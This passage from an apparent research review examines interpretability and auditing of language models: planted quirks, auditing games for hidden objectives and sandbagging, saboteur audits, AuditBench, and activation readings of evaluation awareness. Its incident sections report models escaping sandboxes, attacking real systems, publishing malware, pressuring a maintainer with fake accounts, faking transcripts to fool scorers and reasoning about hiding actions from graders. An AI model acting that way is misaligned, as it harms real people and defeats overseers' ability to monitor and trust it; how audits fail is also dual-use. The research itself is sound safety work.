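In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. The models still differed widely in how easily activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the J-lens could reveal the quirk, which suggests that these tools pick up more than a model's disposition. No training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to read. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

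Quirks were usually hardest to read in students, which are models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers. Activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in students, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the direct training data leaves a signature, and that students don't inherit it because they are trained only on their teacher's ordinary-looking answers. Quirks that the team worked into a model's normal post-training were also often hard to read. This is strong evidence that tests on the usual model organisms overstate how well the tools work.

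Mixing in unrelated data is a less dependable remedy than it first seemed. Minder and colleagues found that even one unrelated example for every ten relevant ones greatly reduced the traces. Szablewski and colleagues mixed in as much unrelated data as relevant data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, this lowered the oracles' accuracy twice, raised it twice and made little difference four times. Logit-lens scores fell somewhat more often than they rose, but many were too low to interpret.

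The results may disagree partly because mixing can weaken the planted belief itself, as Minder and colleagues saw most clearly in a small Llama model. A weaker belief should be harder to read, regardless of how mixing affects the trace. Szablewski and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the strength of each quirk roughly constant.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, note that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities, and that most earlier work did not check for this. They re-examined 19 of the models with planted quirks and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had stayed closer to the original model, so tests on damaged models may understate how well it works. Its performance had a rank correlation of 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test and 0.61 with the quality of ordinary chat.

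If the lens depended only on the side effects of heavy-handed training, we would expect the opposite. A damaged model organism may therefore make a tool look worse than it is, while a strong trace makes it look better. The 19 models all have about a billion parameters. Wang and colleagues report a correlation, which some other difference between the training methods could explain.

The best results in the study by Szablewski and colleagues generally required comparing a model with its original version. Outside such experiments, an auditor may have no suitable version for comparison. When a company fine-tunes an open model for a narrow purpose, the original is available, and the trace left by fine-tuning is useful evidence of what the company taught the model. If an aim emerged gradually during a developer's main training run, there would probably be no clean original to compare against and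 no set of documents describing the aim.

### Secrets that no researcher planted

Some models withhold information for reasons unrelated to interpretability research. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) used Chinese models that often refuse questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests or answer them falsely. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they evidently know at least some of the facts. The researchers prepared 90 questions and more than 1,500 facts that truthful answers might contain, then tested two Qwen3 models.

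Black-box methods again did well. The most reliable ways to get true answers were to have the model continue plain text without the usual chat format, show it examples of truthful answers, and fine-tune it to be honest about unrelated subjects. None eliminated false answers.

To detect lies, Casademunt and colleagues asked the censored model whether its own answer was false, which worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. Probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and took less compute to run, so activations carry a usable signal about a secret that nobody planted for a test. But the researchers used the probes only to judge whether an answer was false. Such a probe can flag a false answer about Tiananmen Square without revealing what the model knows about it.

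## Blind audits by people and by AI agents

Researchers who plant a secret in a model know what to look for, but an auditor with an unfamiliar model doesn't. Auditing games measure how much this difference matters. A red team prepares a model with a flaw, and a blue team investigates the model without knowing what the flaw is.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game on their version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose hidden objective was to please reward models. They planned to give teams a day of open-ended investigation, then point out one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask what caused it. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed biases of reward models and identify more than 90% of the 52 biases.

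Three of the four teams had the model's weights and its training data. The data included 4.5 million passages of pretraining text, about one in 10,000 of which was an invented document about reward model biases. The fourth team, from outside Anthropic, could only query the model. The table shows how long each team worked before discovering that the model knew about the biases.

| Team | Access | Route to the discovery | Hours worked | Total researcher-hours |
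|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature for reward model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAEs and prefill attacks, then a similar feature | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights, data, no SAEs | Prefill attacks, then a keyword search of the data | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Queries only | None | Over 14 | Over 70 |

One researcher in New York produced the first team's result alone, solving the game in 90 minutes, before most colleagues in California had woken up. The organisers then moved everyone who hadn't seen the solution into a separate team so that they could still play.

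This researcher gave the model sentences that echoed the game's instructions and inspected the most active SAE features. The second sentence was "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher went through almost 200 features at its full stop before reaching one about reward model biases. Reading the features at the word "behaviors" would have been much quicker. The training passages that activated the reward model feature included the invented documents, which explained the rest.

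The second team started by chatting with the model and listing its odd habits. It found a feature that was active when the model abruptly changed course, for example to recommend a film at the end of an answer. The team then looked at features with similar directions, one of which was active on text in angle brackets. Through that feature, the team found a few dozen training examples, out of about 70,000, in which the red team had accidentally left the label of a hidden scratchpad. The team used this label in prefill attacks, which uncovered more odd habits, and then listed the habits in a single prompt. The eighth most active feature on that prompt was about reward model biases.

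The third team had the model's weights but never read its activations. The team made the model begin its answers with a supposedly private scratchpad and a reminder of what not to mention, then drew hundreds of samples. Some samples mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, the fictional source of the biases. The team was about to search the data for these terms when it found the documents by accident, through a fictional person's name that appeared in two places.

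The fourth team came close at times, noticing that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10 on average. But it identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause. Without the training data, it couldn't rule out the more ordinary explanation that Anthropic had trained each behaviour into the model separately.

### Reading the model or searching its data

All three successful teams made their breakthrough by finding the invented documents. People interpret an SAE feature by looking at the texts that activate it, so they can also use features to find documents in the training data. Marks and colleagues therefore checked whether an ordinary search could have replaced the SAE. They searched the data for passages similar to the first team's successful sentence, using a small open-source embedding model, which converts passages into vectors that lie close together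 when their meanings are similar. One of the invented documents was the 20th closest match.

This search didn't use the model under investigation, so it can't have revealed anything the model had learned. The first team's SAE may have worked in much the same way, by matching a sentence about AI behaviour to documents about AI behaviour. If so, that team's success, though the fastest in the audit, is weak evidence that reading activations helps.

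Later tests were more favourable to SAEs. When the query was an example of the model's behaviour, such as a recipe with unnecessary chocolate, text search usually failed because a recipe doesn't resemble a document about reward models. The SAE still showed features for reward model biases on some of these examples. Marks and colleagues also looked at the token that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats. They found 83 features active there more than 90% of the time, two of which were about reward model biases. An auditor could reasonably read through 83 features, and no text search could have linked ordinary chats to those biases.

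However, these tests were not blind, and the researchers had trained the SAE on a corpus that contained the invented documents. A feature active at the start of nearly every answer could also be one of the constant traces that fine-tuning leaves.

The tools also can't be ranked by the hours in the table, because the teams differed in size and experience. The team without SAEs needed a third as many researcher-hours as the second team. Access to the data seems to have mattered more than access to activations, although even the data may not have been essential. In a later test, 11% of the replies to one of the third team's prefill attacks mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. The model would also list all 52 biases if asked directly about the Oxford study. Marks and colleagues conclude that interpretability can in principle add real value to an audit, but that they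 would need more blind experiments to be confident.

### Finding models that underperform on purpose

Every team in that game knew that something was wrong with its model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), the blue team received five models and had to work out which ones were sandbagging, which means concealing a capability, for example by deliberately doing badly on a test of hacking skills. The team could therefore also fail by flagging models that weren't sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute ran the game with researchers from FAR.AI and Anthropic.

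Two of the models sandbagged. Cedar, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, imitated a Llama model with 8 billion unless the prompt contained a password. Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges, and only when its tool descriptions had their usual indentation. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team had made them look odd. One overused double negatives, as Oak did, and another sometimes switched languages while reasoning. The third was a copy of the small Llama model with extra layers that did nothing, which made it look like a large model performing badly.

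In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. It read transcripts, tried different prompts and used probes to detect deception. The team classified only Oak correctly. It suspected all three innocent models and concluded that only Cedar should be deployed.

The probes had pointed to the right answer on Cedar. To train them, the team had recorded activations while each model played an honest or a dishonest character making statements about the world. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the team wasn't sure that the probes were detecting deception, so it gave them little weight.

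The blue team had good reasons to doubt the probes. Double negatives triggered them, as the red team had hoped. On Oak, the scores didn't rise when the blue team told the model to sandbag, so the team rightly disregarded them. On one model that wasn't sandbagging, the scores looked high compared with a small set of ordinary chats, but the difference disappeared when the team used a larger and more varied set. The team had no principled way to tell the one correct signal from these false or meaningless ones.

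In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. Training on a single correct answer from a test was enough to restore a sandbagger's performance on that test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team identified it. The team also cleared one of the innocent models. It wrongly stopped suspecting Oak because it ran out of time to try the method on the hacking challenges, and it finished with two of the five models correct. Later analysis showed that the method would have raised Oak's score on those challenges by 35 percentage points. The method could still have misled the team, since innocent models sometimes improved too.

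The blue team left out SAEs because training one for each model would have taken too long. After the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging, Taylor and colleagues applied a public SAE for Llama to the two sandbaggers. Some of the most active features concerned programming errors, hedging and refusal, which an auditor might have found suspicious. But on the same tests, the most active feature in the original Llama, which wasn't sandbagging, was about refusing an unethical request, even though the model hadn't refused anything. The researchers remain divided on whether SAEs would have helped.

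This game may have been harder than a real case because the red team trained the sandbagging directly into the models, so they may never have represented what they were doing as deliberate. A model whose sandbagging comes from its own reasoning might leave more for a probe to detect. But the game was also easier in one way, because the rules prohibited training the models to evade probes.

### Saboteurs that did not hide

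Anthropic audits new models before releasing them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of that audit on three saboteurs and two harmless models. The team had trained the saboteurs, all variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, to damage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but had not trained them to evade audits. One saboteur wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging the company.

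Petri, an automated auditing agent, produced about 2,100 transcripts for the audit. A researcher who normally takes part in Anthropic's audits then had two hours to judge all five models. He classified all of them correctly and was more than 97% confident about each saboteur.

The automated part of the audit would not have been enough to catch more than one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage, but its overall reports on the other two saboteurs left it out. Those two models' average scores also looked no worse than those of the harmless models, which behaved erratically too. The researcher found the evidence by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning or bizarre behaviour.

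Treutlein and colleagues describe only behavioural tests and a person reading transcripts. Their result shows that an audit can succeed without reading activations when a model misbehaves openly, but not what reading them would have added. The researchers want to repeat the game with saboteurs that make only subtle errors, hide their aims, or behave well when they recognise an audit. Internal tools could add more in those cases, because the transcripts may contain nothing incriminating.

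### Replacing the human auditor

A person can't play the same game again after learning the answer, so each of these games gives only a few results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead used an AI agent to audit 56 models. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B given one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

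The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They taught it with either example conversations or 40,000 invented documents, then used one of two forms of adversarial training to teach the model to deny it. In the milder form, the model imitated denials. In the stronger form, called KTO, it also learned from its own earlier confessions as examples of what not to say. Models trained with KTO confessed less often.

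The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the target in every condition, and in most it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model checked whether any of them was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of target and tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
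|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with automatically generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling with automatically generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefill attacks with automatically generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues plain text without the usual chat format. The three best tools used a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts, run them on the target and return the results. When the agent wrote the prompts itself, the same three methods succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than chat.

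The researchers also worked hard to make the white-box tools usable. They recorded activations on 50 general questions, such as ones about the model's goals. They filtered the SAE's output by removing features that concerned only grammar, then discarding token positions where the remaining features had no common theme. For the logit lens, they kept only positions where its prediction at layer 50 differed greatly from the model's final output. Even so, neither tool helped the agent much on any of the four types of model. Activation oracles and one form of steering were the best white-box tools, and each beat plain chat on 8 of the 14 behaviours.

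### When a target is harder to audit

The agent's success depended more on how the researchers had trained the target model than on which tool the agent had. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on invented documents and then trained to imitate denials, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then given the stronger KTO training.

White-box tools helped only with the easiest type of model, which had learned from documents and imitated denials. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with KTO training. On conversation-trained models with KTO, nine of the 12 tools did worse than plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

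The best black-box tool also depended on the type of model. Text completion with generated prompts succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, whichever denial training they had received, probably because these models were continuing the kind of text they were trained on. Its advantage mostly disappeared on conversation-trained models with KTO.

The researchers found a fault in the KTO training when they scanned about 11,000 of the agent's transcripts for behaviour that they hadn't planted. In a fifth of the transcripts, the target wrote the user's next message as well as its own. They traced this to the KTO data, where about 11% of the examples had a user's message in place of the model's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments, so the published figures don't come from the faulty models.

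SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. Some models were sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. On the document-trained version that had imitated denials, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy until the bias became obvious. But on the same model, the agent found the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools, so it didn't need an SAE.

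By contrast, no white-box tool helped with the model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. When the agent had the model generate users' messages, the invented users often said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent a reason to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and it found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

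### Why useful evidence may not help the agent

Some tools produced relevant evidence in simple tests but didn't make the agent more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

The agent often barely used the tool, and in two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, it never tried the feature. When it could write the beginning of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway, which wasted the method's main advantage. Generating the prompts automatically solved much of this problem, and a stronger agent would probably need less help.

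A noisy tool can also distract the agent from a strategy that works. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to flaws it didn't have, which the agent then investigated. After reading Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the target only about a third as often as it otherwise would. In half of these runs, it used its questions to test ideas from Petri, such as whether the model wanted to preserve itself. An SAE could distract an agent in the same way, since a long list of features nearly always contains something that sounds sinister.

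The last problem is turning evidence into the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected answers to the tests. The SAE showed a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. But the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating. The feature's relevance is easy to see for someone who already knows about the cheating, but an auditor starts without that knowledge.

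This problem would remain even if every label were accurate. It also affects audits that use individual neurons, which some researchers now prefer to SAE features. An agent could search for neurons about test cases, as Shone and Dunlap did for harmful text, but only if it already suspected that the model was cheating on tests.

### An audit without the training data

A tool that writes sentences might close part of this gap by supplying the hypothesis. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on the model from the original auditing game. Their agent used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the paper on that game. To succeed, the agent had to discover that the audited model was exploiting its knowledge of reward model biases.

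Anthropic's earlier auditing agents had solved this task with an SAE trained on the invented documents, but failed with an SAE trained without them. This fits the suspicion that the SAE mainly helped the agents search the data. For the new test, the researchers trained both an SAE and an NLA on general text that contained none of the documents.

Agents with the NLA could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and applied the NLA to the answer. The descriptions labelled the behaviour as an example of known reward model biases, most often at the token that opens the assistant's turn, where Marks and colleagues had also found relevant features. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They showed features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea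 that connected them.

This is the best evidence so far that reading activations can replace access to training data in an audit. But it comes from one model, and the researchers knew more than a real auditor would. They placed the NLA just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward model biases. The output of NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so an auditor who happened to choose that layer would have found the biases without learning what caused them.

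The NLA also started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained information from the invented documents. A small hint in an activation might have been enough for it to fill in the rest from its own weights. In that case, its descriptions would still be useful leads but weaker evidence of what the model was representing at that moment.

When agents also had the full set of training data, the NLA raised their success rate. When they had only the pretraining text, which contained the documents, they usually searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately, so the NLA was little more than a distraction. Agents with only the pretraining text even did better than those with the full set. Agents tended to assume that a flaw must come from the later stages of training, and they spent most of their time searching data from those stages when they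 had it.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted behaviour can show up as a concept that is active in the model but absent from the conversation, while a behaviour that arises in ordinary use may have no such sign. The CHIVE study, which Karvonen and colleagues published in August 2026, tested behaviours that arise in ordinary use, taken mainly from responses to real users' requests. Tools for reading activations didn't improve agents' predictions in that study.

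One case involved Gemma 3 27B and a function called randomNum, which takes inputs named "max" and "min". With the values 10 and 2, it returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names were evidently an important cause.

The researchers turned experiments like this into a prediction test. An agent read the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The researchers counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it changed the rate by 15 points or less. Some agents had only the transcript. Others could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

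All three tools failed to help on both models tested. Weak agents can't fully explain this, because the main agent was Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than the auditor in AuditBench. The result was the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the prompts and settings for each tool, but that didn't help either.

The agents took the tools' output into account. It sometimes helped them, for instance by revealing an association the model had memorised, but it misled them about as often. The output usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but not the causal link between them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's descriptions made that link explicit in only 0.6% of cases. For an agent that had already read the transcript, most of the other output was noise or repetition.

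Supporters could reply that these tools are meant only to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues tested this on four case studies published by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, including the one on planning a rhyme. A Claude Opus model could guess the cause in each one from a description of the behaviour alone. This weakens the case for using an NLA to suggest hypotheses, although someone would still have to work out which guess is right.

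Asking the model may not get around the problem either. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict how edits would change its own behaviour, and its predictions improved considerably, but a Llama model trained on the same examples predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well. Qwen therefore seemed to use what it had learned from the examples, and it showed no sign of special access to its own computation.

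The test covered only behaviours with a cause that someone could change by editing the prompt, and in practice making the edit would be easier than consulting a tool. A hidden objective acts across many prompts, so it might be easier to read from activations than the influence of a misleading name. The researchers also allowed the tools only to read activations, because an agent that could change them would nearly be running the experiment it was supposed to predict. But an auditor who wants to know whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test is also asking what caused a behaviour, and has no equally clean edit to check the answer.

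## Internal readings of frontier models before and after release

Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. Nobody had planted a flaw in the model or knew whether it had one, so researchers had no known answer to compare with a reading of its activations. This is always the case with production models, so researchers who study them need another way to check what a tool shows.

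### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sonnet 4.5's perfect score was weak evidence of how it would behave outside tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic changed the model's activations to weaken this recognition, its rate of misbehaviour rose to roughly 8%.

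The method was very simple. As Nanda, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, describes it, the team compared activations on a pair of prompts, one like "you're in a test" and the other like "you are talking to a real user". The difference gave a direction for test awareness, which the team subtracted while the model worked on the alignment tests:

v = h(test) − h(real user)

h′ = h − α · v

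Here α sets the strength of the change. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not beat this vector, although researchers had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts. The result fits the benchmarks in which plain probes detected a known property better than SAE features did.

A direction from a single pair of prompts may reflect differences between them other than test awareness. Suppose the first number in an activation tracks whether the model is in a test and the second tracks how formal the text is. If the activation is (3, 2) for the test prompt and (1, 1) for the other, their difference v is (2, 1). With α = 1, subtracting v from an activation of (4, 5) gives (2, 4), which lowers formality as well as test awareness. In the real model, a similar unintended change could cause some of the misbehaviour.

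Nanda, Engels and colleagues say a core difficulty is verifying that a behaviour depends on test awareness and isn't a side effect of the intervention. One control would be to subtract unrelated directions of the same length and see whether misbehaviour rises as much. The 8% figure could also be too low, because the steering only partly solved the problem. Either way, Anthropic could no longer treat 0% as an estimate of how the model would behave with real users.

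Developers could instead try to make their tests more realistic, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues think it is very difficult to construct realistic enough data, at least in the long term. Steering has the advantage of acting directly on the model's recognition that it is being tested, whichever detail of the test led to that recognition.

### "Fake" and "fictional" in the Jacobian lens

Lindsey's team knew which concept it wanted to suppress, but the Jacobian lens (J-lens) can show test awareness to researchers who haven't chosen a concept in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens's output during alignment evaluations. When the researchers ablated the directions for these words, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies that it had otherwise concealed.

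The ablation is the important check because it shows that the model's good behaviour partly depended on what the lens had found. It also supports the steering result on Sonnet 4.5 with a different method. The J-lens directions come from the words a model is likely to say, while the steering vector came from a pair of prompts, so their side effects should differ somewhat.

Words like "fictional" in a model's activations are ambiguous evidence that it has recognized a test. Gurnee and colleagues also found that a model's activations marked its own responses as "fictional" when it was playing a character other than Claude. The word may therefore only indicate that the model is telling a story, and ablating it could then remove a distinction the model needs for ordinary requests.

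The lens also showed reactions to a test scenario, including "leverage", "manipulation" and "panic", even when the model's output didn't state them. Outside alignment tests, it showed Sonnet 4.5 detecting a bug in code and treating suspicious search results as a prompt injection. Such readings could help an auditor decide which transcripts to examine, because they indicate how the model has assessed a situation before it acts.

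Some of these reactions come from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues compared a post-trained model with its base model and found that only the post-trained one showed reactions such as empathy or concern about safety while still reading the user's message. The post-trained model's activations also showed signs of self-monitoring. For example, "BUT" appeared when the researchers began its answer with words that went against its preferences, and "damn" appeared when it failed to suppress a thought it had been told not to have.

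The team then tried to change these internal reactions through training. In counterfactual reflection training, a model learns to state ethical principles if someone interrupts it and asks it to reflect. The training doesn't directly reward better conduct when the task is uninterrupted, but the model's conduct improved there too. Words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-lens readouts, and ablating them largely reversed the improvement.

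This training method is promising, but it makes the lens harder to use as an independent check, because training a model on what it would say about its conduct also changes which words the lens shows. The new words did affect behaviour in this experiment, but training another model might produce the same words without the conduct. An auditor who finds "honest" in a readout should therefore repeat the ablation before treating the word as evidence that the model behaves honestly.

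### What the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 found

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped Anthropic trace an odd behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 to a mistake in its training data. Early versions of the model sometimes answered in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied an NLA to these transcripts during the pre-release audit. In one case, the NLA's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker with English as a second language.

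The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne", so "vodka" does not seem to explain the Russian reply. The researchers also searched for language names in the descriptions of five transcripts, which switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each case, the target language appeared in the descriptions well before the model wrote anything in it.

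This led the team to search the training data, where it found malformed examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Such examples could teach a model that some English prompts should be answered in Russian, and guessing the user's native language would help it predict which ones.

The training data is the best independent check in this group of cases, because anyone with access can inspect it without the NLA. It doesn't confirm all of the NLA's account, since the model could have learned the association without forming a belief about the user. Retraining without the faulty examples would test whether they caused the switching. Still, the audit gave Anthropic something specific to fix, which a list of features for "Russian" would not have done.

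Evaluation awareness is harder to check because there is no record of what a model believes. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*, a summary of recent research, reports that the NLA indicated awareness in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations of Opus 4.6. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. On transcripts from ordinary use, the NLA indicated awareness in 4% of cases.

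The difference between 4% and 5% is only two detections in 200 transcripts, and it would take thousands of transcripts to tell the two rates apart reliably. Some of the ten evaluations may have been well above the threshold, but the count doesn't show how far. The 4% may also include correct detections, because a real user's request can look like a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that they can't check these readings against the truth, so they tested whether the readings changed as expected. The NLA's readings indicated awareness more often on evaluation transcripts than on real use, and less often after the researchers rewrote evaluations to be more realistic. Steering the model's awareness also shifted the readings in the predicted direction.

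Together, these checks make it likely that the NLA detects something related to being tested. The rewriting experiment doesn't rule out Šekrst and Geld's objection that the NLA may detect only that a prompt is artificial, because making a prompt more realistic changes both how artificial it is and how suspicious the model is. The steering experiment is better evidence because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but it depends on the steering direction being specific to awareness of being tested.

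### Unwritten reasoning about graders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report that the audit of Claude Mythos Preview found unstated reasoning about grading in the model's training transcripts. This appears to be the kind of reasoning about obscuring actions from a grader that the Institute for Security and Technology described.

Such a finding is more specific than evaluation awareness. A model can recognise a test and still do the task properly, but if it is working out what a grader can see, it may be looking for a way to avoid doing the task.

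The causal evidence for such readings is less direct than in the language-switching case. The experiment that changed "reward" to "penalty" in NLA descriptions used only a toy prompt and Opus 4.6. To confirm a reading of Mythos Preview, researchers would need to return to the original training episode, change the internal state that the reading describes, and see whether the model still obscured its actions.

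### Reading a model after an incident

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four such incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Gooding (2026) writes in *Anthropic Identifies Biased Reasoning and Recklessness as Drivers of Claude’s PyPI Attack* that Claude Mythos 5 published malware on PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and compromised a security vendor.

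Anthropic found these incidents by searching text. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic filtered them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that matched. This search found all four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

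Internal readings are more relevant to why the models acted as they did. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, and that Anthropic's interpretability team has invested significantly in them. He cites this assessment and a later one, of an incident at the UK AI Security Institute.

On 31 August, while the in-depth analysis was still under way, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier models. The full assessment in September gave much the same explanation, attributing the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness.

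Anthropic's account of the incident at the UK institute can be compared with the institute's own. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went outside the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, according to the institute (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute says no real-world harm resulted, while Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

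In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated the case on the institute's behalf, using simulated replications of the evaluation. They analysed what the model did and wrote, and asked it questions about the scope of its task. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

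These behavioural experiments led to much the same diagnosis as Anthropic's earlier assessment, so reading activations doesn't seem to be necessary to reach it. They leave open whether Mythos 5 believed its own justifications, because a model that sincerely misjudges its situation can write the same text as one that rationalises an attack. AISI found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the attack rate, which suggests that the supposed simulation wasn't the deciding factor. Reading the activations at the moment of the attack could provide more evidence, but only if the tool could distinguish a belief that the target is simulated from a passing mention of the idea.

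According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two investigations also left Anthropic and the institute disagreeing on whether newer Claude models attacked less often because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. The same question arose with Sonnet 4.5 a year earlier. Researchers could test this by suppressing test awareness in the newer models and seeing whether the attacks return.

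The expected effect of suppressing test awareness is less clear for Mythos 5 than for Sonnet 4.5, which behaved better when it recognised a test. Mythos 5 used the idea that its situation was simulated to justify behaving worse. Suppressing awareness could therefore make one model more dangerous and another less so, and an evaluator can't correct a test score without knowing which effect applies. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

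### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have read

Nobody seems to have done a comparable reading of activations for OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environments and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Redwood Research and METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Henry (2026) points out in *Unread, Not Unreadable* that their evidence consisted of about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board.

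The agents had tried to tamper with some of that evidence. METR found that they had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained successful small-scale fakery, and it couldn't rule out that it had missed better attempts. Activations would have been useful here, because editing a transcript doesn't change the activations that produced it.

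Henry searched METR's 91-page report and OpenAI's 51-page report and found no mention of "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic" in either. Investigators might have read activations without reporting it, but that seems unlikely, because METR couldn't query the main model involved and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Without the model or saved activations, nobody could apply a lens or an NLA afterwards.

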